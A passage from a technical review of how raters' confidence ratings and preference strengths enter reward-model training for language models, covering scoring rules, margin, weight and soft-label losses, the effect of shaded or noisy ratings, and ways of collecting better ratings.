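*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists peer prediction and the truth serum as ways to elicit honest feedback for training language models. Researchers have also used these methods for other subjective judgments. *Effort-aware Fairness* (2025) asked people on Prolific about fairness and paid a $5 "honesty bonus" to the 10 percent who scored highest on a simplified truth serum. Like other prizes for top scorers, this bonus can reward risky answers.

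Zhang, Pennock and colleagues (2025) address this problem in *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*, with human feedback for AI in mind. They want a scoring method under which honesty gives a rater at least as good a chance of passing any given score as any other strategy. The rater would then have no reason to misreport because of a threshold bonus or a dislike of risk. They find that no existing method achieves this without strong assumptions, and they design one that does when raters have two possible answers. Their method suits a choice between A and B better than a confidence scale with many levels.

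Other researchers apply these methods to AI models instead of human raters. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* uses the truth serum as a training reward, so no participant needs the formula explained. The score can still be wrong when the model's answers and predictions don't match. In one group, the model always gave the same answer but its predictions were still spread across more than one option, and the group received a high score when it should have received zero.

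*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) uses peer prediction to evaluate and train language models. It calls the assumption that participants share the same starting beliefs the biggest barrier to using peer prediction in practice, and proves that a large and diverse pool of participants can make up for differences in those beliefs. A developer can add models to a pool fairly cheaply, but every additional human rater has to be paid to read the same two answers.

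## How confidence ratings enter the training of a reward model

The standard method for training reward models uses only the raters' choices, so a developer who has also collected confidence ratings has to decide how to use them. Options range from discarding comparisons the rater was unsure about to treating each rating as a probability. Researchers have mostly tested these options with preference strength instead of confidence, and often with strengths that came from AI models.

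### The loss on plain choices

For each comparison, the reward model gives the chosen answer a score r1 and the rejected answer a score r2. Training adjusts the model to reduce a penalty called the loss:

−log σ(r1 − r2), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)).

Here σ(r1 − r2) is the Bradley–Terry probability of the choice the rater made. OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes the score difference as the log odds that a labeler will prefer one answer to the other.

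When the two scores are equal, the loss is 0.69. It falls to 0.22 at a gap of 1.39, where the model gives the rater's choice an 80 percent chance, and to 0.05 at a gap of 3. The ordinary loss treats every choice as certain, and only an infinite gap gives a probability of 100 percent, so the loss never reaches zero. Training on one pair alone would therefore keep widening the gap in smaller and smaller steps. Kim, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Margin Matching Preference Optimization*, see this as a cause of overfitting.

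### Four ways to use a rating

If d stands for r1 − r2, the four main methods change the loss as follows.

| Method | Loss for one comparison |
|---|---|
| Drop weak preferences | −log σ(d) if the rating passes a cutoff, otherwise 0 |
| Add a margin m | −log σ(d − m) |
| Multiply by a weight w | −w · log σ(d) |
| Use a soft label q | −q · log σ(d) − (1 − q) · log σ(−d) |

A margin makes training push the scores of the two responses further apart. With a margin of 3, a gap of 3 between the scores gives the same loss as a gap of zero would without a margin. Meta tried this for Llama 2. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives Meta's margins as 3, 2, 1 and 0 for the four levels from "significantly better" to "negligibly better".

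Multiplying a comparison's loss by 3 has the same effect as including the comparison three times. Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA introduced this weighting, using weights of 3, 2 and 1. Unlike a margin, a weight doesn't specify how far apart the two scores should be. Weights matter mainly when comparisons conflict and the model can't fit them all.

A soft label makes the loss a weighted average of the losses for the two possible choices. With q = 0.8, the loss for the rater's choice has a weight of 80 percent and the loss for the opposite choice has a weight of 20 percent.

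To see how much the methods differ, suppose one rater says A is much better than B, and another says B is slightly better. The table gives the score gap between A and B that minimizes the combined loss on these two ratings, using published values for each method.

| Method | Values for "much" and "slightly" | Best gap in A's favor | Predicted chance of preferring A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain choices | None | 0 | 50% |
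| Drop "slightly better" | None | No limit | Approaches 100% |
| Margin | 3 and 1 | 1.00 | 73% |
| Weight | 3 and 1 | 1.10 | 75% |
| Soft label | 0.95 and 0.75 | 0.41 | 60% |

The developer's choice of values matters as much as the choice of method. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes a scheme with weights of 10, 3 and 1 instead of 3, 2 and 1. With the same answers from raters, those weights would raise the predicted chance in the example from 75 to 91 percent.

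### How a soft label sets the score gap

The soft-label loss has a lowest point at a finite gap. Its slope with respect to d is

σ(d) − q.

If the model's probability is below q, widening the gap reduces the loss. If it is above q, widening the gap increases the loss. The best gap is therefore where σ(d) = q, and solving for d gives

d = log(q / (1 − q)).

| Soft label | Fitted score gap |
|---|---|
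| 50% | 0 |
| 60% | 0.41 |
| 70% | 0.85 |
| 80% | 1.39 |
| 95% | 2.94 |
| 99% | 4.60 |
| 100% | No limit |

This is the logarithmic scoring rule again, applied to the reward model. The model's probability takes the place of the report and q that of the belief, so the model scores best when its probability equals q.

The score gaps also have to add up across comparisons. If raters are 80 percent sure that A beats B and 80 percent sure that B beats C, the two gaps of 1.39 add up to 2.77, which means a 94 percent chance that A beats C. If the raters say 85 percent for that pair, no set of scores can match all three ratings, so training produces scores that fit them only approximately.

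When several raters label the same pair, only the average of their soft labels affects the best gap. Ten plain choices that split eight to two lead to the same gap as one soft label of 0.8. Liu and colleagues use this property in their theory, which assumes that errors in the labels cancel on average. Under that assumption, plain choices and finer labels have the same expected loss, so a developer with unlimited data would gain nothing from the finer labels.

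Finer labels are less noisy, which helps when data is limited. For a pair where 80 percent of people prefer A, a plain label of 0 or 1 has a variance of 0.16. If 60 percent of raters choose 1 and 40 percent choose 0.5, the variance falls to 0.06, and if everyone reports 0.8, it falls to zero.

Apple appears to have used soft labels. Afsharrad and colleagues cite its 2024 models as an example, and *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025) describes a similar preference loss for their successors. Apple also checked random samples of its preference data and found that human graders disagreed on about 20 to 30 percent of it, usually on subjective, difficult or obscure prompts. A training target of 100 percent is too high for many of the disputed pairs.

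### Which methods need a real probability

Only the soft label uses the rating as a probability. If a rater writes 80 to mean "fairly sure", the model still learns a reward gap of 1.39. The rating also has to refer to the event the developer wants the model to predict.

A developer can drop weak preferences knowing only how the ratings rank, for example by keeping the top half. Margins and weights require numbers, but these aren't probabilities, and the developer usually makes them up. A margin is measured in the same units as the reward model's scores, so a margin of 3 has less effect on a model whose scores for two responses typically differ by 10 than on one whose scores typically differ by 1.

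Afsharrad and colleagues avoid made-up numbers by having the model learn where each level begins. Suppose it learns that "slightly better" starts at a gap of 0.5, "better" at 1.5 and "much better" at 3. The model treats raters as noisy, so for a pair with a gap of 2, the chance of the label "better" is

σ(3 − 2) − σ(1.5 − 2) = 0.73 − 0.38 = 35 percent.

The same calculation gives 27 percent for "much better" and 20 percent for "slightly better". Training adjusts the scores and boundaries together to make the raters' labels as likely as possible. The labels need to be in the right order, but nobody has to decide how far apart they are.

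Kaufmann and colleagues use even less information. Their method sorts comparisons by strength within a group, such as all those from one rater, and trains the model to put its score gaps in the same order. When comparisons are grouped by rater, raters don't have to mean the same thing by "clear." When a group contains only one comparison, the method reduces to the ordinary loss.

### What human strength labels have added

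None of the experiments described here trained a reward model on probabilities that people had stated. The closest evidence comes from human labels of preference strength.

Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues report in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) that margins improved the accuracy of Meta's Llama 2 helpfulness reward model, especially when the two answers were easy to tell apart. Meta changed its practice for Llama 3, discarding the two weakest preference levels and, according to Liu and colleagues, treating the other two alike. They object that this wastes labels Meta had already paid for.

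Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA directly compared ratings with plain choices. They trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on 6,766 human-labeled pairs and tested it on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 comparisons in which one answer is known to be better. They repeated the experiment with a model already trained to predict helpfulness scores.

| Loss | From scratch | After training on helpfulness scores |
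|---|---|---|
| Plain choices | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| Margin | 91.5 | 93.0 |
| Weight | 92.7 | 93.7 |

Weights added about one point both times, while margins added little or nothing. In the first column, the gain from weights came mostly from harder chat questions and safety questions, but the reasoning score fell from 97.9 to 96.0. The researchers report one score per method, so some of these differences could be due to chance in training. The strengths were also averages of several people's ratings, so a single rater's labels might help less.

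The improvement hardly carried over to finished assistants. Wang and colleagues also used direct preference optimization, which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. On Arena Hard, a test of answer quality, the assistants scored 52.8 with plain choices, 52.6 with margins and 52.9 with weights, each plus or minus about three points.

The most extensive recent test, by Afsharrad and colleagues, was published in March 2026. They trained three language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters as reward models on NVIDIA's human preference-strength labels from HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, then tested them on two benchmarks, RewardBench and RM-Bench. Their best method learned the boundaries between strength levels, assuming they were the same in both directions. It beat margins, weights and soft labels in 7 of the 12 combinations of model, dataset and benchmark.

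Averaged over all 12, it scored 71.1 percent, compared with 69.4 for weights, 69.1 for margins and 66.8 for soft labels. Two other versions that also learned the boundaries averaged about 68, below weights and margins, so the benefit depends on the version used. The low score for soft labels is weak evidence against confidence ratings, because the researchers, not the raters, chose the probability for each strength label.

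These comparisons leave out the most useful baseline, a model trained on plain choices. Afsharrad and colleagues include one only in a separate analysis of a single Llama model trained on HelpSteer2. The baseline made 433 errors on RewardBench, and their method made 282. The count of 282 may not cover the whole benchmark, because that many errors on all 2,985 comparisons would mean 91 percent accuracy, which is higher than the method's reported score in three of the four categories.

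The researchers also found that when the models ranked a pair wrongly, the average score gap was 3.8 for the model trained on plain choices and 0.5 for the model trained with their method. They take this as a sign that their model's mistakes are mostly on close calls. But their training includes a penalty that keeps the boundaries from growing, which may shrink all the scores. A gap of 0.5 could be small in one model and large in another, so putting both sets of scores on the same scale would have made the comparison more convincing.

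Human labels of preference strength probably carry some useful information, but direct comparisons with plain choices give mixed estimates of how much. Kaufmann and colleagues, for example, found a small and statistically insignificant gain.

### Larger gains with strengths from models

Liu and colleagues tested soft labels with about 80,000 existing comparisons. They used a strong reward model to calculate the probability that each answer was better. They treated these probabilities as the truth and generated coarser labels that matched them on average, so the labels met their theory's assumption by design. They then trained two small models on each kind of label, with five runs per combination.

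| Training labels | Llama, RewardBench accuracy | Gemma, RewardBench accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Plain choices | 76.7% | 82.4% |
| Three levels | 80.2% | 85.8% |
| Five levels | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| Exact probabilities | 81.9% | 87.0% |

The gain from three levels requires only that raters be able to report a tie. But these labels all came from simulated raters, which have no habits in using the scale and whose errors cancel by construction, so the results show what a developer could gain from unusually good ratings.

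A second experiment varied the share of ties among 32,768 comparisons. Without ties, the Gemma model chose the better answer in 94 percent of held-out comparisons from the same dataset, but its probabilities were far too extreme. Its average loss against the strong model's probabilities was 6.5, compared with 0.69 for always answering 50 percent. With a quarter of the data tied, the loss fell to 0.60. Accuracy on RewardBench rose from 83.2 to 84.9 percent for Gemma but hardly changed for Llama. When every pair was tied, both models failed, because they could fit the data perfectly by giving all answers the same score.

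Kim and colleagues turn the difference in quality between two answers, m, into a soft label σ(γm), where they tune γ. By the formula for the fitted gap, the best score gap is then γm, so doubling the difference in quality doubles the score gap. With quality ratings from GPT-4, the method raised RewardBench scores from 63.6 to 65.7 for a small reward model and from 73.3 to 74.6 for a larger one.

They also trained assistants directly on preferences from Reddit, using the difference in votes between two replies as m. The assistant scored 7.23 out of 10 on MT-bench, a set of questions graded by GPT-4, compared with 6.49 when trained on choices alone and 6.84 before any training on preferences. People cast those votes, but a vote total combines many people's reactions and depends partly on how many saw the reply, so it doesn't measure how sure any one rater was.

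A developer can estimate how strong a rater's preference is from choices alone, without confidence ratings. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling Requires Automatic Adjustment Based on Data Quality*, trained ten reward models on Anthropic's human preference data, each with the data in a different order. They estimated the strength of each preference as the gap between the scores of the chosen and rejected answers, averaged across the ten models. The average gap was negative for about a quarter of the pairs, which means the models on average favored the answer the rater had rejected.

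The researchers checked these estimates using GPT-4 as a stand-in for human judgment. It agreed with 96 percent of the original choices in the group with the highest strengths, 54 percent in the group nearest zero and 16 percent in the lowest group. If this holds for real people, a confidence rating is worth paying for only if it adds something a developer can't work out from the choices. A longer report by the same group, *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024), found that soft labels on ambiguous pairs didn't help the model tell similar answers apart, while margins helped slightly.

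### Asking which preference is stronger

Chittepu and colleagues want to replace numerical strength with another comparison. A judge sees two preferences, such as A over B and C over D, and says which is stronger. If the first is stronger, its loss is

−log σ[(rA − rB) − (rC − rD)].

The difference in reward between the two responses in the weaker preference becomes the margin for the stronger preference. The researchers hold this margin fixed during each training step because the model could otherwise lower the loss by reversing the weaker preference.

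They argue that people find it easier to make comparisons than to give consistent numerical ratings. They cite research on other labeling tasks in which choosing the best and worst items was more reliable than rating each one. But their own experiments used no human judgments of strength. In the first, they derived the comparisons from AI quality scores and trained a small assistant directly on them. It scored 78.9 on RewardBench, compared with 75.5 for plain choices and 77.5 for margins taken directly from the quality scores.

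In the second, GPT-4.1-mini judged which preferences were stronger in a set of 5,000. The RewardBench score was 73.5, slightly below the 73.9 for plain choices, but another AI model preferred the assistant's answers to those of the plain-choice assistant 65 percent of the time. A human rater would have to read four answers to make each of these strength judgments, and the researchers used two judgments for every original preference. For long answers, that could cost more than asking for a confidence rating.

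### Dropping doubtful pairs or keeping them

Experiments have given conflicting results on whether developers should discard weak preferences. Discarding them helped in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, where a small AI model supplied both the labels and the confidence ratings. For one pair of models, keeping the most confident half of the labels raised accuracy from 65.9 to 67.5, and keeping only the top 30 percent added another 0.2 points.

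Kim and colleagues found the opposite with GPT-4's ratings. Training on all pairs gave an MT-bench score of 7.40. Dropping pairs with equal ratings, only 6 percent of the data, lowered it to 6.93, and keeping only the 35 percent with the largest differences gave 7.07. Removing so few uninformative pairs oddly lowered the score most, which suggests that chance has a large effect on these scores and is a reason for caution about the 7.53 that the researchers' own soft-label method scored on the same data. They found that dropping weak pairs could help with the noisier Reddit preferences.

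Wang, Zheng and colleagues sorted the Anthropic data by estimated preference strength and trained a separate reward model on each tenth. Models trained on the weakest fifth did worse than chance, and those trained on the next fifth did about as well as chance. The model trained on the strongest tenth wasn't the best, because it overfitted. A developer who kept only the most confident ratings might lose the moderately difficult comparisons from which the model learns the most.

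### AI raters that predict how people divide

A developer could also use an AI rater that outputs a probability. *Judging with Confidence*, from October 2025, trains language models to predict what share of a population would prefer answer B to answer A. Because the language model outputs a probability for each pair instead of a score for each answer, it doesn't rely on the Bradley–Terry model.

The researchers tried two kinds of training data. In the first, ten votes on each of 5,000 prompts gave an estimated share, and the model learned to write that number. In the second, there was only one vote on each of 50,000 prompts. The model stated a probability p and received a reward of

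1 − (p − y)²,

where y is 1 if the vote went to B and 0 if it went to A. This is the quadratic scoring rule, without the problem of risk aversion, because training pushes the model toward the highest average reward.

Training on single votes worked better than training on ten votes per prompt. For one model, the average squared error against the share from ten votes was 0.076 with single votes, 0.097 with ten votes per prompt, and 0.126 without training. The logarithmic rule gave 0.093. The researchers attribute the improvement to the greater variety of prompts, though the two approaches also used different training methods. If the result carries over to human labeling, a developer with a fixed budget might do better to buy one choice on each of many pairs than repeated judgments on a few.

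All the training votes came from Gemini 2.5 Flash, which played a randomly chosen persona each time. Human judgments were used only in a final test of about 1,000 comparisons, each labeled by three experts. The trained model agreed with the majority 73 percent of the time, compared with 66 percent for GPT-4. That test measures whether the model picks the more popular answer, so it doesn't show whether the model can tell a unanimous panel from one that split two to one.

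## What distorted ratings do to the reward model

A model trained on soft labels learns the confidence that raters report, including any distortion in it. *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026) found that models trained on people's soft labels reproduced human uncertainty more closely than models trained on single answers or computer-generated soft labels. That study didn't involve reward models or payment rules.

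No one seems to have directly measured how paid raters' confidence errors affect a reward model. The Pittsburgh urn results can illustrate how large the effect might be, but only if we assume that raters distort their judgments of AI answers the way the students distorted known probabilities.

### How shading shrinks the score gaps

Danz and colleagues describe the pull to the center with a formula that, for a center of 50 percent, becomes

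q = (1 − a)p + a/2,

where p is the true belief, q is the report, and a is the share of the distance to 50 percent that the report moves. They estimate a at 0.289 for stated probabilities of 20 and 80 percent, and at 0.149 for 30 and 70 percent. Training on q as a soft label fits a score gap of log(q/(1 − q)), which gives these results:

| True confidence | Shaded report | Gap from honest label | Gap from shaded label | Reduction |
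|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 67% | 0.85 | 0.71 | 16% |
| 80% | 71% | 1.39 | 0.91 | 34% |

Score gaps shrink most for strong preferences, partly because the students moved extreme probabilities further toward 50 percent. The logarithm adds to this effect because score gaps grow quickly as labels approach 100 percent. If a stayed at 0.289 all the way up the scale, a rater who was 99 percent sure would report 85 percent, and the gap would fall from 4.60 to 1.72. This is a further extrapolation, since the experiment didn't test stated probabilities above 80 percent.

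The formula describes an average over students who shaded by very different amounts. Danz and colleagues also describe the bias as a person reporting the center with probability a and telling the truth otherwise. Both versions produce the same average label, and so the same fitted gap.

Collecting more ratings doesn't remove this error, because a shared pull toward the center breaks Liu and colleagues' assumption that errors cancel on average. But a shaded rating can be more informative than a plain choice. Suppose 80 percent of people prefer answer A, and every rater knows this but reports 71. Each report is 9 points off, while a choice recorded as 0 or 100 percent is off by 80 or 20 points. It would take the average of about 20 plain choices to match the mean squared error of one shaded rating. With more than that, the plain choices would be more accurate because their errors cancel. Real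 raters rarely know the population's preferences so well, so the advantage of shaded ratings would be smaller in practice.

### When smaller gaps do no harm

The scores matter mainly for what they do to the language model in later training. Developers usually reward the language model for high scores and penalize it for moving away from the starting model. For a given question, training maximizes

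Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log[π(y)/π₀(y)].

Here π(y) is the trained model's chance of giving answer y, π₀(y) is the starting model's chance, r(y) is the score, and β is the strength of the penalty. The two sums combine into

−β Σ π(y) log[π(y) / (π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β))].

Apart from a constant, the sum in this expression measures how far π is from a distribution proportional to π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β). It is smallest when the two match, so the best policy, meaning the best set of chances for the possible answers, is

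π*(y) ∝ π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β).

This formula divides every score by β, so if shading multiplies every score gap by the same factor c, the developer can multiply β by c and get exactly the same policy. For example, suppose the starting model is equally likely to give A or B, the score gap is 1.39 in A's favor, and β is 1. The trained model then gives A 80 percent of the time. If all gaps shrink by a third, A's share falls to 72 percent, and lowering β to two-thirds brings it back to 80 percent.

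Developers who normalize reward scores may correct a common scale factor without knowing about the shading. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes this normalization as common practice. Without it, shrunken scores can slow training. Multiplying all scores by c multiplies their variance by c², and the paper proves that the minimum training time for a given improvement scales as the variance raised to the power −1/3. If all gaps between scores shrank by 34 percent, that minimum would rise by about 32 percent. The paper also shows that a reward model that ranks every pair correctly can make training slower than a less accurate one does if it gives likely answers nearly equal scores.

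The Pittsburgh estimates don't fit the harmless case exactly, because the gaps shrink by different factors. Uneven shrinkage can change rankings even when every label still favors the right answer. Suppose raters are 95 percent sure that A beats C, 80 percent sure that B beats D and 80 percent sure that D beats C, and nobody compares A with B. With honest labels, A scores 2.94 above C and B scores 2.77 above C, so A ranks first. If a is 0.289 for all three comparisons, the differences become 1.52 and 1.82, and B ranks first whatever the value of β.

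Shading also matters if a developer reads the scores as predictions. Bai and colleagues checked whether score gaps matched how often people preferred the higher-scored reply. They wanted to infer from a rise in reward how often people similar to their crowdworkers would prefer the new model. If raters are 80 percent confident and right 80 percent of the time, a shaded gap of 0.91 would lead the developer to predict 71 percent. Retuning β would correct the language model's incentive but not this prediction.

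### When some raters shade more than others

Suppose half the raters are 80 percent sure that A is better, and the other half are 80 percent sure that B is better. If they all report honestly, the average label is 50 percent and the reward model gives A and B equal scores.

Now suppose the second group understates its confidence and reports 65 percent. Its label for A is then 35 percent, so the average becomes (0.80 + 0.35)/2 = 0.575. The reward model gives A a lead of 0.30, although the groups are evenly divided. Later training can greatly magnify this small lead. With β at 0.1, a language model that started out equally likely to give either answer would end up giving A 95 percent of the time. Retuning β changes how strongly the language model favors A, but A stays ahead at every setting.

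A report of 65 percent implies heavier shading than in Pittsburgh. If the second group reported 71 percent instead, the average label would be 0.543, and the same training would produce A 85 percent of the time.

The average label could favor A even if honest raters are a minority. They would need to make up more than a third of the total if the others shade their ratings to 65, and about 42 percent if the others shade to 71.

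The size of the error depends on how the developer uses the ratings. In the table, the honest group reports 80 percent or "better", and the cautious group reports 65 percent or "slightly better". "Better" has a margin or weight of 2 and "slightly better" has 1, as in Meta's and NVIDIA's schemes.

| Use of the ratings | Predicted chance of preferring A |
|---|---|
| Plain choices | 50% |
| Soft labels | 57.5% |
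| Margins | 62% |
| Weights | 67% |
| Drop everything below 70% or "better" | Approaches 100% |

The filter does the most damage because it removes every vote for B, and the reward model then treats a divided population as unanimous.

Two groups of raters could shade their confidence ratings by different amounts if one group holds stronger views or sees more detail about how the bonus works. In the tournament study by Danz and colleagues, the men seem to have held stronger views than the women.

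The same rater might also shade their ratings more at some times than at others. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers how changes in a rater's state while they work could systematically distort labels, and argues that the distortion may persist through reward modeling. For instance, if tired raters report less confidence and an employer always assigns medical questions at the end of a shift, the reward model could learn smaller reward gaps between medical answers than between other answers.

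### Filters that depend on the rater

Consistency filters can also remove one side of a disagreement. In the harm ratings that Ghafouri and colleagues studied, such a filter would remove many of the more permissive raters. Demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained little or none of the raters' inconsistency, so recruiting a more representative group probably wouldn't fix the imbalance.

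Filtering by preference strength seems safer when the measure of strength doesn't depend on the rater's own caution. In *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on the plain choices in Anthropic's data, then used the gaps between its scores to select pairs with large, similar differences. A new reward model trained on those pairs was more accurate, and the language models later trained with it also improved.

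To check the score gaps, Lin and colleagues had GPT-4 judge 512 pairs twelve times each. GPT-4 agreed with the original human labels 83 percent of the time in the 20 percent of pairs with the largest gaps, and less than half the time in the 20 percent with the smallest. A cautious rater's labels can pass this filter because it doesn't use her confidence ratings. The filter can still exclude minority opinions, because the first reward model learns mainly from the majority.

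### Overstated confidence and plain choices

If raters overstate their confidence, the fitted reward gaps grow. A rater who is 70 percent sure but reports 90 raises the gap from 0.85 to 2.20. Errors near the top of the scale have the largest effect. Raising a report from 90 to 99 percent adds 2.40 to the gap, while lowering it from 90 to 80 removes only 0.81.

If every rater reports 100 percent confidence, as the linear payment rule encourages, the soft labels record only which option each rater chose, and the data are no worse than an ordinary preference dataset.

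Labels of 100 percent can also cause problems. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* describes training on the pairs with the strongest estimated preferences. With plain choices as labels, the loss fell quickly to zero and the model learned superficial patterns. Soft labels kept the loss above zero and led to much better performance. The researchers also found that label smoothing, which replaces a label of 100 percent with a slightly lower one, reduced the harm from wrong labels. Smoothing uses the same arithmetic as shading, except that the developer chooses the amount and applies it to everyone's labels.

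Shading can also partly cancel overconfidence. Suppose a rater believes she is 90 percent likely to be right but is right only 70 percent of the time. Her honest report produces a gap of 2.20, but the correct gap for her accuracy is 0.85. If a is 0.289, she reports 78 percent and the gap is 1.29, which is closer to correct. A payment rule that made her more honest would make this label worse unless the developer also adjusted for her overconfidence.

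Shading confidence ratings doesn't change the recorded choices as long as raters still choose the answer they prefer. The developer is more likely to record the wrong choice if it infers the choice from a single 0-to-100 scale. In Pittsburgh, some students reported a number on the wrong side of 50 percent, and more did so when they saw the payment numbers. Raters can't make that mistake if they pick an answer first and then report a number from 50 to 100.

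### Experiments that added errors to labels

Most of the reward-model experiments described here reversed some of the choices at random, which *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) calls a standard way to simulate noise. None of the experiments used errors people made in stating their confidence.

Random reversals provide indirect evidence about shading because they have the same effect on the average label. If a developer reverses a share f of the choices, a pair that 80 percent of raters would have decided for A now has an average label of

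(1 − 2f) × 0.8 + f.

This is the shading formula with a = 2f. The Pittsburgh estimates therefore correspond to reversing about 7 percent of choices at 70 percent confidence and 14 percent at 80 percent confidence. Reversals also add randomness, so they should do more harm than uniform shading with the same average.

Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, reversed some of the choices in four public datasets and trained reward models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters. They conclude that performance holds up until 30 to 40 percent of the labels are wrong. With 30 percent reversed, the models kept between 79 and 95 percent of their best accuracy. At the low end of that range, a model whose best accuracy was 70 percent would fall to about 55 percent, only 5 points better than guessing.

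The reversals mostly moved the models' probabilities toward 50 percent, as the formula predicts, and many of their rankings stayed correct. When Shen and colleagues reversed 30 percent of the labels in one dataset, the average calibration error fell from 0.183 to 0.086. Models trained on the original labels were apparently overconfident, so moving their predictions toward 50 percent brought them closer to the observed frequencies.

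Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, tested how errors in preference choices affect the trained language model. They treated an 11-billion-parameter reward model as the truth, generated choices with a controlled share of errors, and trained a much smaller language model on those choices with direct preference optimization. They then measured how often the trained model's answers scored higher than the starting model's.

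Below an error rate of 30 percent, each 10-point increase in error lowered this win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40 percent, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped when 45 percent of the choices were wrong, but did harm when the choices were completely random.

One of their noise types is close to the harmless case. It divides every true score gap by the same number before drawing the choices, which leaves the ranking unchanged. On the dialogue task, halving the gaps raised the error rate from 20 to 30 percent. The trained model still got somewhat worse, because plain choices between answers with closer scores contain more noise. Uniformly shrunk soft labels wouldn't add this noise.

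Gao and colleagues also tried a stronger penalty for moving away from the starting model, but it generally didn't help and sometimes hurt. This fits the formula for the best policy, in which smaller gaps require a weaker penalty. Dropping low-confidence pairs helped with some kinds of noise.

Afsharrad and colleagues distorted preference strengths instead of choices. They shifted some of the human labels in HelpSteer2 up or down by one level and replaced others with random picks from the seven levels. They then retrained the best-performing version of their reward model.

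| Change to the labels | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.3% | 65.4% |
| Half shifted by one level | 82.9% | 66.9% |
| All shifted by one level | 84.6% | 64.7% |
| A quarter random | 80.4% | 65.5% |
| Half random | 75.7% | 62.9% |
| All random | 53.2% | 45.2% |

Shifting every label by one level, up or down with equal probability, made almost no difference. Afsharrad and colleagues call this systematic noise and say the model's learned boundaries absorb the bias. But the upward and downward shifts largely canceled out, and a pull toward the center would not. A one-level shift also can't reverse which answer is preferred. The result suggests that a reward model can tolerate imprecise strength labels if the choices are mostly right.

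The random labels resemble shading more closely. Random picks from a symmetric scale average to a tie, so replacing a quarter of the labels moves the average strength a quarter of the way to the center, about as far as in Pittsburgh. The score fell by about four points on one benchmark and didn't change on the other. Some of that drop could be chance, since the results for shifted labels also varied by a few points in no clear order. Many of the random labels also favored the wrong answer, which ordinary shading wouldn't cause.

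Real labeling errors are less evenly spread than simulated ones. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 39 percent of the labels in Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data are noisy, and notes that raters disagree more on complex or ambiguous questions. If raters also distort their ratings most on those questions, a simulation that flips labels at random across the whole dataset could miss a serious error in one part of it.

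*From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) used real human choices. In two datasets of simulated robot-hand movements, people's choices contradicted the task's built-in reward 55 and 60 percent of the time. Random guessing would contradict it only half the time, so people may have been judging something other than what the reward measured. The researchers attribute their method's limited performance on the task to these labels. In a separate test on simulated four-legged robots, every preference-based method got worse as the share of reversed choices approached 50 percent.

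A standard accuracy test can miss some of the damage that distorted ratings do. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) trained reward models for simulated control tasks on choices with and without errors, then compared the learned rewards with the true one. The model trained with errors was closer to the true reward than the model trained without them on the kind of behavior seen in reward training, but further from it on the behavior that came up in later policy training. To detect this damage, a developer would therefore need to test the reward model on answers from the language model being trained with it, as well as on pairs like those the raters saw.

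## Collecting better ratings and correcting them afterwards

A developer can try to prevent distorted confidence ratings by changing how it questions and pays raters, or it can estimate the distortion later and reverse it. Prevention is safer, because some distorted ratings no longer contain the information needed to correct them.

### Five ways to ask

Most of the evidence in this table comes from questions about urns, dice and facts, so applying it to comparisons of AI answers is an inference.

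| Method | What it could fix | Main cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat fee and a request for accuracy | Removes the financial reason to misreport | Raters may not think hard | As accurate online as paid methods, or more so, but with more answers of 50 percent on factual questions |
| Bonus, with only a statement that honesty pays best | Avoids showing numbers that draw people toward 50 percent | Known answers to score against, and raters' trust | Fewest false reports in Pittsburgh |
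| Bonus, with the rule in the opening instructions | The same, and raters can check the rule | Reading time and a quiz | About as accurate as the statement alone in Pittsburgh |
| Price list | Makes the reason for honesty easier to see | Longer instructions and a weaker incentive per dollar | Mixed |
| Training with feedback on accuracy | Overconfidence, which payment rules don't correct | One to two paid hours per rater | One study of debate judges, which couldn't isolate the effect of training |

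The flat fee is a sensible starting point for crowdworkers. Burdea and Woon told their flat-fee workers to be as accurate as possible and pointed out that they had nothing to gain by reporting a number they didn't believe. An employer who copies this method should tell workers both things. The later online comparison by Banko-Ferran and colleagues favored unpaid reports even more clearly.

Explaining a bonus takes longer than explaining a flat fee, but it adds little cost. Workers in Burdea and Woon's study spent about 66 seconds on the payment instructions and quiz with a flat fee, and about 160 seconds with either bonus method. At $16 an hour, the extra time costs roughly 40 cents per rater, paid once. Finding items with trustworthy answers to score the ratings against costs far more.

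If an employer wants to use a price list, Healy recommends allowing only one switch between the bet and the lottery. He also advises asking about one randomly chosen person instead of a share of people. A preference rater would be asked, "How likely is another rater, picked at random, to choose A?" Suppose the rater thinks the share who prefer A is equally likely to be 40 or 80 percent. If asked for the share, she may not know whether to give the average or one of the two values. If asked about one person, her only honest answer is 60 percent.

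Training with feedback needs enough items to show a pattern. If a rater marks 50 items "90 percent sure" and gets 70 percent right, the standard error of that 70 is about 6.5 points, so the employer can be fairly sure she is overconfident. Five items would be too few to show this. The feedback should show how often she was right at each level of confidence. Feedback on what each report earned made the Pittsburgh students less accurate.

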